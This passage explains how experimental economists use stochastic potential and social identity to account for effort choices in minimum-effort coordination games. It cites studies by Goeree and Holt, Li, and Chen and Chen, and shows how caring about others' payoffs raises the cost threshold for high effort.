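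People's choices remained scattered, so a single profile cannot describe them. Goeree and Holt therefore maximise a stochastic potential, which is the expected potential plus a term that rewards randomness. They estimated the weight on this term from the pairs' choices and used it to predict play in new games with three players. Li (2023) applied both forms of the potential to players who know only their own effort costs. Both forms predict that this private information lowers effort at first but makes little difference in the long run. In the early rounds of Li's experiment, pairs with extremely high costs did choose lower efforts on average.

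Chen and Chen report in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* that play in most minimum-effort experiments converges to the potential's maximum or moves towards it. The exceptions include experiments in which competition between groups raises effort. Chen and Chen produced a similar shift by giving students a shared group identity before they played Goeree and Holt's game with $c=3/4$. Students with a strong shared identity learned to coordinate on high effort, although the potential computed from the money payoffs is highest at low effort.

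Their explanation is that these students cared about each other's earnings, which changes the potential. If each player gives weight $s$ to the others' average payoff and $1-s$ to her own, the threshold for $c$ rises from $1/n$ to

$$\frac{1}{n(1-s)}.$$

For pairs with $c=3/4$, high effort maximises the new potential when $s$ exceeds one third. The prediction therefore depends on how much people care about one another, which the payoff table does not show. Unless experimenters measure $s$ separately, they can fit either outcome by choosing $s$ after seeing the results.
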